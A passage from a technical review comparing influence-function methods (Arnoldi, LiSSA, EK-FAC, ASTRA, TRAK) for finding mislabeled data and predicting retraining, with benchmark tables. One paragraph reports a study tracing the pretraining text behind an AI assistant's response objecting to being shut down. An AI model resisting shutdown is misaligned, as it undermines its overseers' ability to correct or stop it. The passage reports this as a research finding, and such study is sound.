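| Arnoldi | 5% | 24.0 | 30.3 |
| RandProj | 1% | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Arnoldi | 1% | 17.8 | 19.6 |

The simple rules removed near-copies, text in the wrong language and pairs with very unequal lengths. Keeping the best 10% by Arnoldi score beat these rules by more than 8 points. Arnoldi improved on unfiltered data by 13.0 points, and RandProj improved on it by 10.8 without using the Hessian. Curvature helped, but most of the benefit came from the gradients alone.

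Arnoldi scores also improved a much stronger cleaning system. They raised BLEU from 36.3 to as much as 37.4 when applied to the data that Microsoft's winning entry in a 2018 filtering competition had selected.

Low self-influence does not guarantee useful data. The cleanest 1% was mostly very short phrases, such as "Statistics Switzerland" and its German equivalent, which probably explains the poor results in the last two rows. On ImageNet, where few labels are wrong, Schioppa and colleagues found that removing the images with the lowest self-influence hurt a retrained ResNet50 more than removing those with the highest.

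Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, continued the Google team's work on noisy text and also reached a mixed view of filtering. They found that removing high-scoring examples helped more when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. They suggest that noise shared by the training and test sets can inflate a model's test score, which hides the benefit of cleaning. They also found that natural outliers can have low as well as high self-influence, so removing a fixed top percentage can miss them.

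### Finding outliers and predicting retraining

None of these tests requires an accurate inverse Hessian. A wrong label usually produces a large gradient. If the label triples the gradient's length without changing its direction, every term of the self-influence becomes nine times as large, and so does the sum of any ten terms. In that case, truncation does not change the ranking. If the eigenvalues are positive, the terms of a self-influence score also cannot cancel, because each is a square divided by an eigenvalue. The influence of one example on another has terms of both signs, so dropping some can change its sign as well as its size.

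In two of the tests, the scored examples were not in the model's training data. The mislabeled CIFAR-10 images came from the test set, and the model that scored Paracrawl was trained on WMT17. Removing an example the model never saw has no effect, so these scores detect unusual examples and do not predict the result of retraining.

Wang and colleagues tested truncation against retraining, using small networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST (a set of clothing images). They computed inverse-Hessian-vector products iteratively and used EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix, to sort directions by curvature. They then projected the products onto five nested subspaces. The smallest contained only directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, and the cutoff dropped tenfold for each larger subspace, down to 0.00001. For each subspace, they measured the LDS against retrained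 models.

Wang and colleagues found that restricting the estimate to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially on both datasets. These directions converged early in the iteration, and the LDS kept rising afterward as the low-curvature ones converged. With their damping constant of 0.0001, a direction at the lowest cutoff has a multiplier about 900 times as large as one at the highest, so we would expect low-curvature directions to matter. The paper cites the Arnoldi method as one that may discard them.

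This is the most direct evidence against truncation, but they did not run Arnoldi iteration, and their eigenvectors were EK-FAC approximations because the true ones required too much computation. The curves also show only one arbitrarily chosen query per dataset, and the low damping gives flat directions more weight. Truncation should also hurt Arnoldi, but the amount of harm for a large model could be quite different.

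The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Ten steep directions can be enough to show that an example's gradient is unusually large, which is often enough to find a bad label. But predicting how retraining without some examples would change the output on z requires knowing how the parameters would shift, and much of that shift can lie in flat directions.

Research on stability shows a similar divide between ordinary influence and self-influence. K and Søgaard had found that ordinary influence scores, between different examples, are very unstable when the model is retrained with a different random seed, data order or batch size. The rank correlation between two runs was below 0.07, and the top 10% of examples overlapped by at most 33%. Bejan and colleagues ran a similar test on self-influence, using Arnoldi with 30 eigenvectors and changing all three settings at once. For LongT5, a language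 model with 220 million parameters fine-tuned to answer questions, the rank correlation was 0.80 and the overlap 78%. For a translation model on Paracrawl, they were 0.77 and 45%.

TracIn, which ignores the Hessian, was even more stable. Bejan and colleagues compared the two methods on the first and last layers of both models, and TracIn had the higher rank correlation in all four cases. The stability of self-influence therefore doesn't depend on the top eigenspace. However, changing LongT5's size or attention mechanism made the rankings noticeably less consistent, so scores from one architecture may be a poor guide to cleaning data for another.

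### Which approximation errors matter most

Truncation is only one source of error. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the others on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits and replaced the Hessian with successively cruder matrices: the Gauss-Newton matrix, then a version without the curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC, which uses the same eigenvectors as EK-FAC but less accurate eigenvalues. For each setting they retrained about 5,000 models to estimate the LDS. More accurate matrices generally gave better scores.

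Small numerical errors sometimes did more harm than large ones. In an eight-layer network after 10 epochs (passes through the data), replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 3.5% of the total approximation error but 72% of the total drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, that replacement caused only 5% of the drop, while ignoring the curvature between layers caused 47% of the drop but only 8% of the error.

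These results favor Arnoldi within the directions it keeps. It avoids all of these errors there because it works with the Hessian itself, including the curvature between layers, and its leading eigenvalues are accurate if n is large enough. This could matter most for models that have not converged.

Hong and colleagues also truncated the spectrum, discarding every eigenvalue with an absolute value below 0.0001 when they inverted each matrix. They used no damping. The exact Hessian still ranked at or near the top on the LDS, so a method can drop the flattest directions and perform well on that measure. However, they did not vary the cutoff, and it is much less severe than keeping only ten eigenvectors for a translation model with 60 million parameters.

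## Comparison with LiSSA, EK-FAC and TRAK

Schioppa and colleagues developed the Arnoldi method to replace LiSSA, which needs a separate run for every vector. Researchers have since found other ways to avoid those runs. EK-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer, and TRAK uses random projections of the gradients.

### Speed and accuracy against LiSSA

Schioppa and colleagues timed several methods on the digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, after giving a fifth of the training images random labels. The times below cover scoring only.

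| Method | Scoring time (seconds) | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| LiSSA, 100 steps, 10% of parameters | 32,300 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| Arnoldi, k = 10 | 0.2 | 95.0 | 84.0 |
| Arnoldi, k = 100 | 1.9 | 98.2 | 92.9 |
| RandProj, k = 100 | 1.9 | 98.6 | 93.9 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 5 | 98.7 | 94.0 |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 42 | 99.7 | 98.7 |

With k = 100, Arnoldi scored the images about 2,600 times as fast as LiSSA, but it first spent 353 seconds computing the eigenvectors. (That timing is for k = 10, but k should make little difference because the 200 Hessian-vector products are the same.) Setup and scoring together therefore took about 355 seconds, 14 times as fast as LiSSA. The advantage grows with the dataset because the setup happens only once. With 100 times as many images, Arnoldi would be about 900 times as fast.

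LiSSA's slightly higher AP is weak evidence that a better inverse helps. LiSSA ran for only ten steps, though it often needs thousands, and TracIn with only the last checkpoint, which ignores curvature, came within a point of LiSSA. RandProj also beat Arnoldi by a point. TracIn with ten checkpoints beat every other method and took about an eighth of Arnoldi's total time. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity may suit this network and task better. The test measures speed well, but it can't show which method inverts the Hessian more accurately.

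### How EK-FAC works

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest of these had about 170 times as many parameters as the largest model in the Arnoldi paper.

EK-FAC starts from the structure of a single layer with m inputs and q outputs, whose weights form a q-by-m matrix. Let a be the vector of inputs and b the gradient with respect to the outputs, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is bᵢaⱼ. The Gauss-Newton entry for any two weights is the average product of their gradients, so each entry averages a product of two inputs and two output gradients.

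An older method, K-FAC, treats the inputs and the output gradients as statistically independent. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages, and the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix becomes

G ≈ A ⊗ S

A is the m-by-m matrix of average products of inputs, and S is the q-by-q matrix of average products of output gradients. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million.

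A Kronecker product is also easy to diagonalize. Its eigenvectors are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and S, and its eigenvalues are the products of their eigenvalues. Diagonalizing these two smaller matrices therefore gives all mq eigenvectors of the layer's block.

K-FAC's independence assumption makes its eigenvalues inaccurate. For example, multiplying the separate averages can understate the curvature when large inputs tend to occur with large output gradients. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured average of the squared gradient component along that eigenvector. This eigenvalue correction, which gives EK-FAC its name, needs only one number per weight.

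With a damping constant c, the inverse applied to a vector v is

(G + cI)⁻¹v ≈ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)(Λ + cI)⁻¹(Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀv

where Q_A and Q_S contain the eigenvectors of A and S, and Λ contains the corrected eigenvalues. The software never builds the large matrix Q_A ⊗ Q_S. It arranges v as a q-by-m matrix V, computes Q_SᵀVQ_A, divides each entry by its eigenvalue plus c, and multiplies by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right. The Anthropic and Toronto researchers set c to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue, which limits how much the flattest directions can contribute.

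A transformer applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word), so each weight's gradient is a sum over tokens. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then computed the corrected eigenvalues from the full sums.

EK-FAC stores m² + q² + mq numbers per layer. That is 3 times the number of weights if the layer has as many inputs as outputs, and 5.25 times if one is four times the other. Ten Arnoldi eigenvectors take up 10 times the number of weights, and the basis of 200 vectors takes up 200 times. EK-FAC therefore keeps every direction within a layer in less space than Arnoldi needs for ten. Like Arnoldi, it avoids LiSSA's bottleneck by computing the curvature once and reusing it for every example.

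EK-FAC sets the curvature between layers to zero and only approximates the eigenvectors within each layer. Arnoldi includes the curvature between layers, which Hong and colleagues found important in a network trained for a long time, but it discards almost every direction. Arnoldi is more general because it works on any parameters for which Hessian-vector products can be computed. EK-FAC needs a formula for each type of layer, and the 52-billion-parameter study applied it only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, leaving out attention and embeddings.

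### What EK-FAC found in large models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compares EK-FAC's estimates with the quantity that Bae and colleagues proposed as a substitute for retraining. EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated with this quantity about equally well, and both did better than plain gradient products, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. The comparison did not include Arnoldi.

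They then looked for the pretraining text that most influenced particular responses, including one in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with that response, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave. Influence also fell to nearly zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order. These results are informative about how larger models generalize, but no one retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to confirm them.

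### A direct test of Arnoldi and EK-FAC

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on the same model. They trained a small GPT-NeoX language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For each of ten test passages, they scored 500 training passages.

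| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Setup | Time per test passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi | 0.071 | 3.35 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

The reference scores come from conjugate gradient, another iterative way to multiply a vector by an inverse matrix, rather than from retraining. The test therefore measures how closely each method reproduces the influence formula on one model, using the Gauss-Newton matrix and a damping constant of 0.0001. The reference scores are approximate because conjugate gradient works best on the full dataset and Bao and colleagues used small batches.

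Even so, Arnoldi's scores agreed with the reference less than plain gradient products did, and the correlation varied between passages by more than its average value. Bao and colleagues ran 200 iterations and kept only 20 eigenvectors, out of about 1.6 million directions. With such light damping, the flat directions have multipliers of up to 10,000, which is when truncation should do the most harm. The result fits the objections to truncation, but heavier damping or keeping more eigenvectors might have narrowed the gap.

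The timings are less convincing. Bao and colleagues write that Arnoldi took about 120 times as long as EK-FAC to score each passage, but their table gives a ratio of 66, or 89 against a version of EK-FAC restricted to the MLP layers. Even 66 seems too high to be due to the method itself. Computing 500 full gradients and multiplying them by the query's gradient took only 5.8 seconds, and projecting those gradients onto 20 stored vectors should add little to that. Bao and colleagues wrote their own Arnoldi code, so inefficient code is a likely explanation.

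LiSSA would probably have agreed better with the reference if it had run for many more steps. In their paper on inverse-Hessian-vector products, Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after J steps with scaling factor α adds roughly 1/(αJ) to the damping. Bao and colleagues used a factor of 0.001 and at most 10,000 steps, which adds at least 0.1, or a thousand times the damping they intended.

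The TRAK row is weak evidence of TRAK's accuracy. TRAK averages over models trained on different subsets of the data and is designed to predict the effect of retraining, so there is no reason to expect it to match the influence formula for a single model.

### How TRAK works

TRAK, a five-step method by Park and colleagues, approximates a neural network with a logistic regression. Statisticians have long had good formulas for how removing a training example affects this simple classifier.

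The first step replaces the model with a linear one. Let π(z) be the probability the model gives to the correct label of z, and define the output

f(z) = log(π(z) / (1 − π(z)))

The usual classification loss, −log π(z), equals log(1 + exp(−f(z))), which is the loss of a logistic regression with output f. If we treat f as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, the network becomes a logistic regression whose input features are the p entries of the gradient ∇f(z).

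The second step multiplies this gradient by a random matrix to get a shorter list φ(z) of d numbers. This projection approximately preserves inner products between gradients. Park and colleagues used d = 4,000 for the language model BERT and d = 20,000 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Storing the random matrix would take more than a terabyte for 300 million parameters and d = 1,024, so their software generates its entries as needed.

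The third step applies a simplified version of the formula for logistic regression. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients of all training examples, the score of x for z is

φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x) · (1 − π(x))

Up to sign, φ(x)(1 − π(x)) is the projected gradient of the loss on x. The expression is therefore the influence formula with the d-by-d matrix ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. Park and colleagues note that using the Gauss-Newton matrix gives the same estimate.

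The fourth step averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of random differences between training runs. It averages the factor 1 − π(x) separately. The last step moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero. This helped on the image tasks with 10 and 1,000 classes, but not on the tasks with two classes.

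TRAK and Arnoldi both reduce each gradient to a short list of numbers by projecting it onto a set of directions. Arnoldi uses the directions of highest curvature, in which the matrix to invert is diagonal, and discards the rest of the gradient. TRAK uses random directions, each of which mixes a little of every direction in parameter space, regardless of curvature. This mixture is noisy, so TRAK needs thousands of coordinates where Arnoldi uses tens. TRAK also has to invert a full d-by-d matrix, where d is the number of coordinates. RandProj skips this inversion and compares the projected gradients directly.

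### Predicting retrained models

Park and colleagues compared these methods using the LDS, which measures how well the scores predict the outputs of retrained models. They ran Google's original Arnoldi code on networks converted to the software it requires, and scaled the gradients to a common length. They found that Arnoldi was much faster than LiSSA but that its scores were "not very predictive". Their results table omits Arnoldi, so this finding is hard to assess in detail. It is still important because, unlike Bao and colleagues, they used the original code and compared the scores with actual retraining.

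On CIFAR-10, TRAK had an LDS of 0.271 and LiSSA had 0.037. TRAK took 20 minutes, while LiSSA would have taken an estimated 20,000. But the comparison was not equal. TRAK averaged 20 models, while LiSSA used one and covered only the last layer, because adding more layers made it diverge or run out of memory. Park and colleagues designed TRAK with the LDS in mind, and on CIFAR-10 they chose the amount of shrinkage that gave the best LDS on the models they had trained.

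Later work suggests that LiSSA's low score had more to do with the inverse than with influence functions. Wang and colleagues introduced ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up a LiSSA-style iteration. To find (G + cI)⁻¹v, it repeats

uᵣ = uᵣ₋₁ − αE⁻¹[(G + cI)uᵣ₋₁ − v]

where E is the damped EK-FAC matrix and α is the step size. The expression in brackets is the remaining error, which is zero once u is correct. Multiplying by E⁻¹ enlarges the correction in flat directions, where LiSSA is slow. If EK-FAC were exact, a single step with α = 1 would give the answer.

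ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects its errors. Its products with G cover the whole network, so the corrections include the curvature between layers that EK-FAC misses. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings for which Wang and colleagues plotted convergence, while LiSSA's best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1.

In many of Wang and colleagues' tests, a single model with ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5, and averaging several models often raised it to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25, probably because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers. ASTRA also outperformed TRAK and TracIn in most settings. Influence functions can therefore predict retraining fairly well if the inverse is accurate, at least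 for the small and medium-sized models in these tests. Wang and colleagues cite Arnoldi but did not include it in this comparison.

### Storage and the cost of a query

The table below compares the methods for a query about one example z. The correlations are from Bao and colleagues. The LDS figures for LiSSA and TRAK are from Park and colleagues, and those for EK-FAC and ASTRA are from Wang and colleagues. The two pairs are only roughly comparable because Wang and colleagues trained their own networks.

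| Method | What it stores | What it discards | Work for a new query | Correlation with reference | LDS on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnoldi | k eigenvectors; k numbers per training example | All but k directions | k projections of one gradient | 0.07 | Low |
| LiSSA | Nothing | Part of the flat directions if stopped early | Up to thousands of Hessian-vector products; all training gradients | 0.52 | 0.04 |
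| EK-FAC | About 3 to 5 numbers per weight | Curvature between layers | A few matrix products per layer; all training gradients | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | Little once converged | Up to a few hundred matrix-vector products; all training gradients | Not tested | 0.6 |
| TRAK | d numbers per training example and model; a d-by-d matrix | Detail lost in random projection | One projected gradient per model | 0.01 | 0.27 |

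LiSSA, EK-FAC and ASTRA all produce a vector with one entry per parameter, which the user must multiply by the gradient of every training example. For a language model, one pass over the whole pretraining dataset would take as much computation as pretraining. The Anthropic and Toronto researchers therefore either searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, or compressed many queries and processed them together in one pass over a sample of the data.

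Arnoldi and TRAK avoid that pass by storing a short list of numbers for each training example. For 100 million examples, TRAK's lists would need 8 TB per model with d = 20,000, compared with 4 GB for Arnoldi's with k = 10. Li and colleagues describe this storage bottleneck in *LoRIF*. But Arnoldi's short lists are useful only if they preserve enough of each gradient to answer the query, and both tests of influence on particular examples suggest that they don't.

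Arnoldi's stored lists give it no advantage over EK-FAC in finding bad labels. Each example's self-influence depends only on its own gradient, so EK-FAC can also score a whole dataset in one pass. Bao and colleagues ran both methods but did not compare them on this task, where Arnoldi has worked best.
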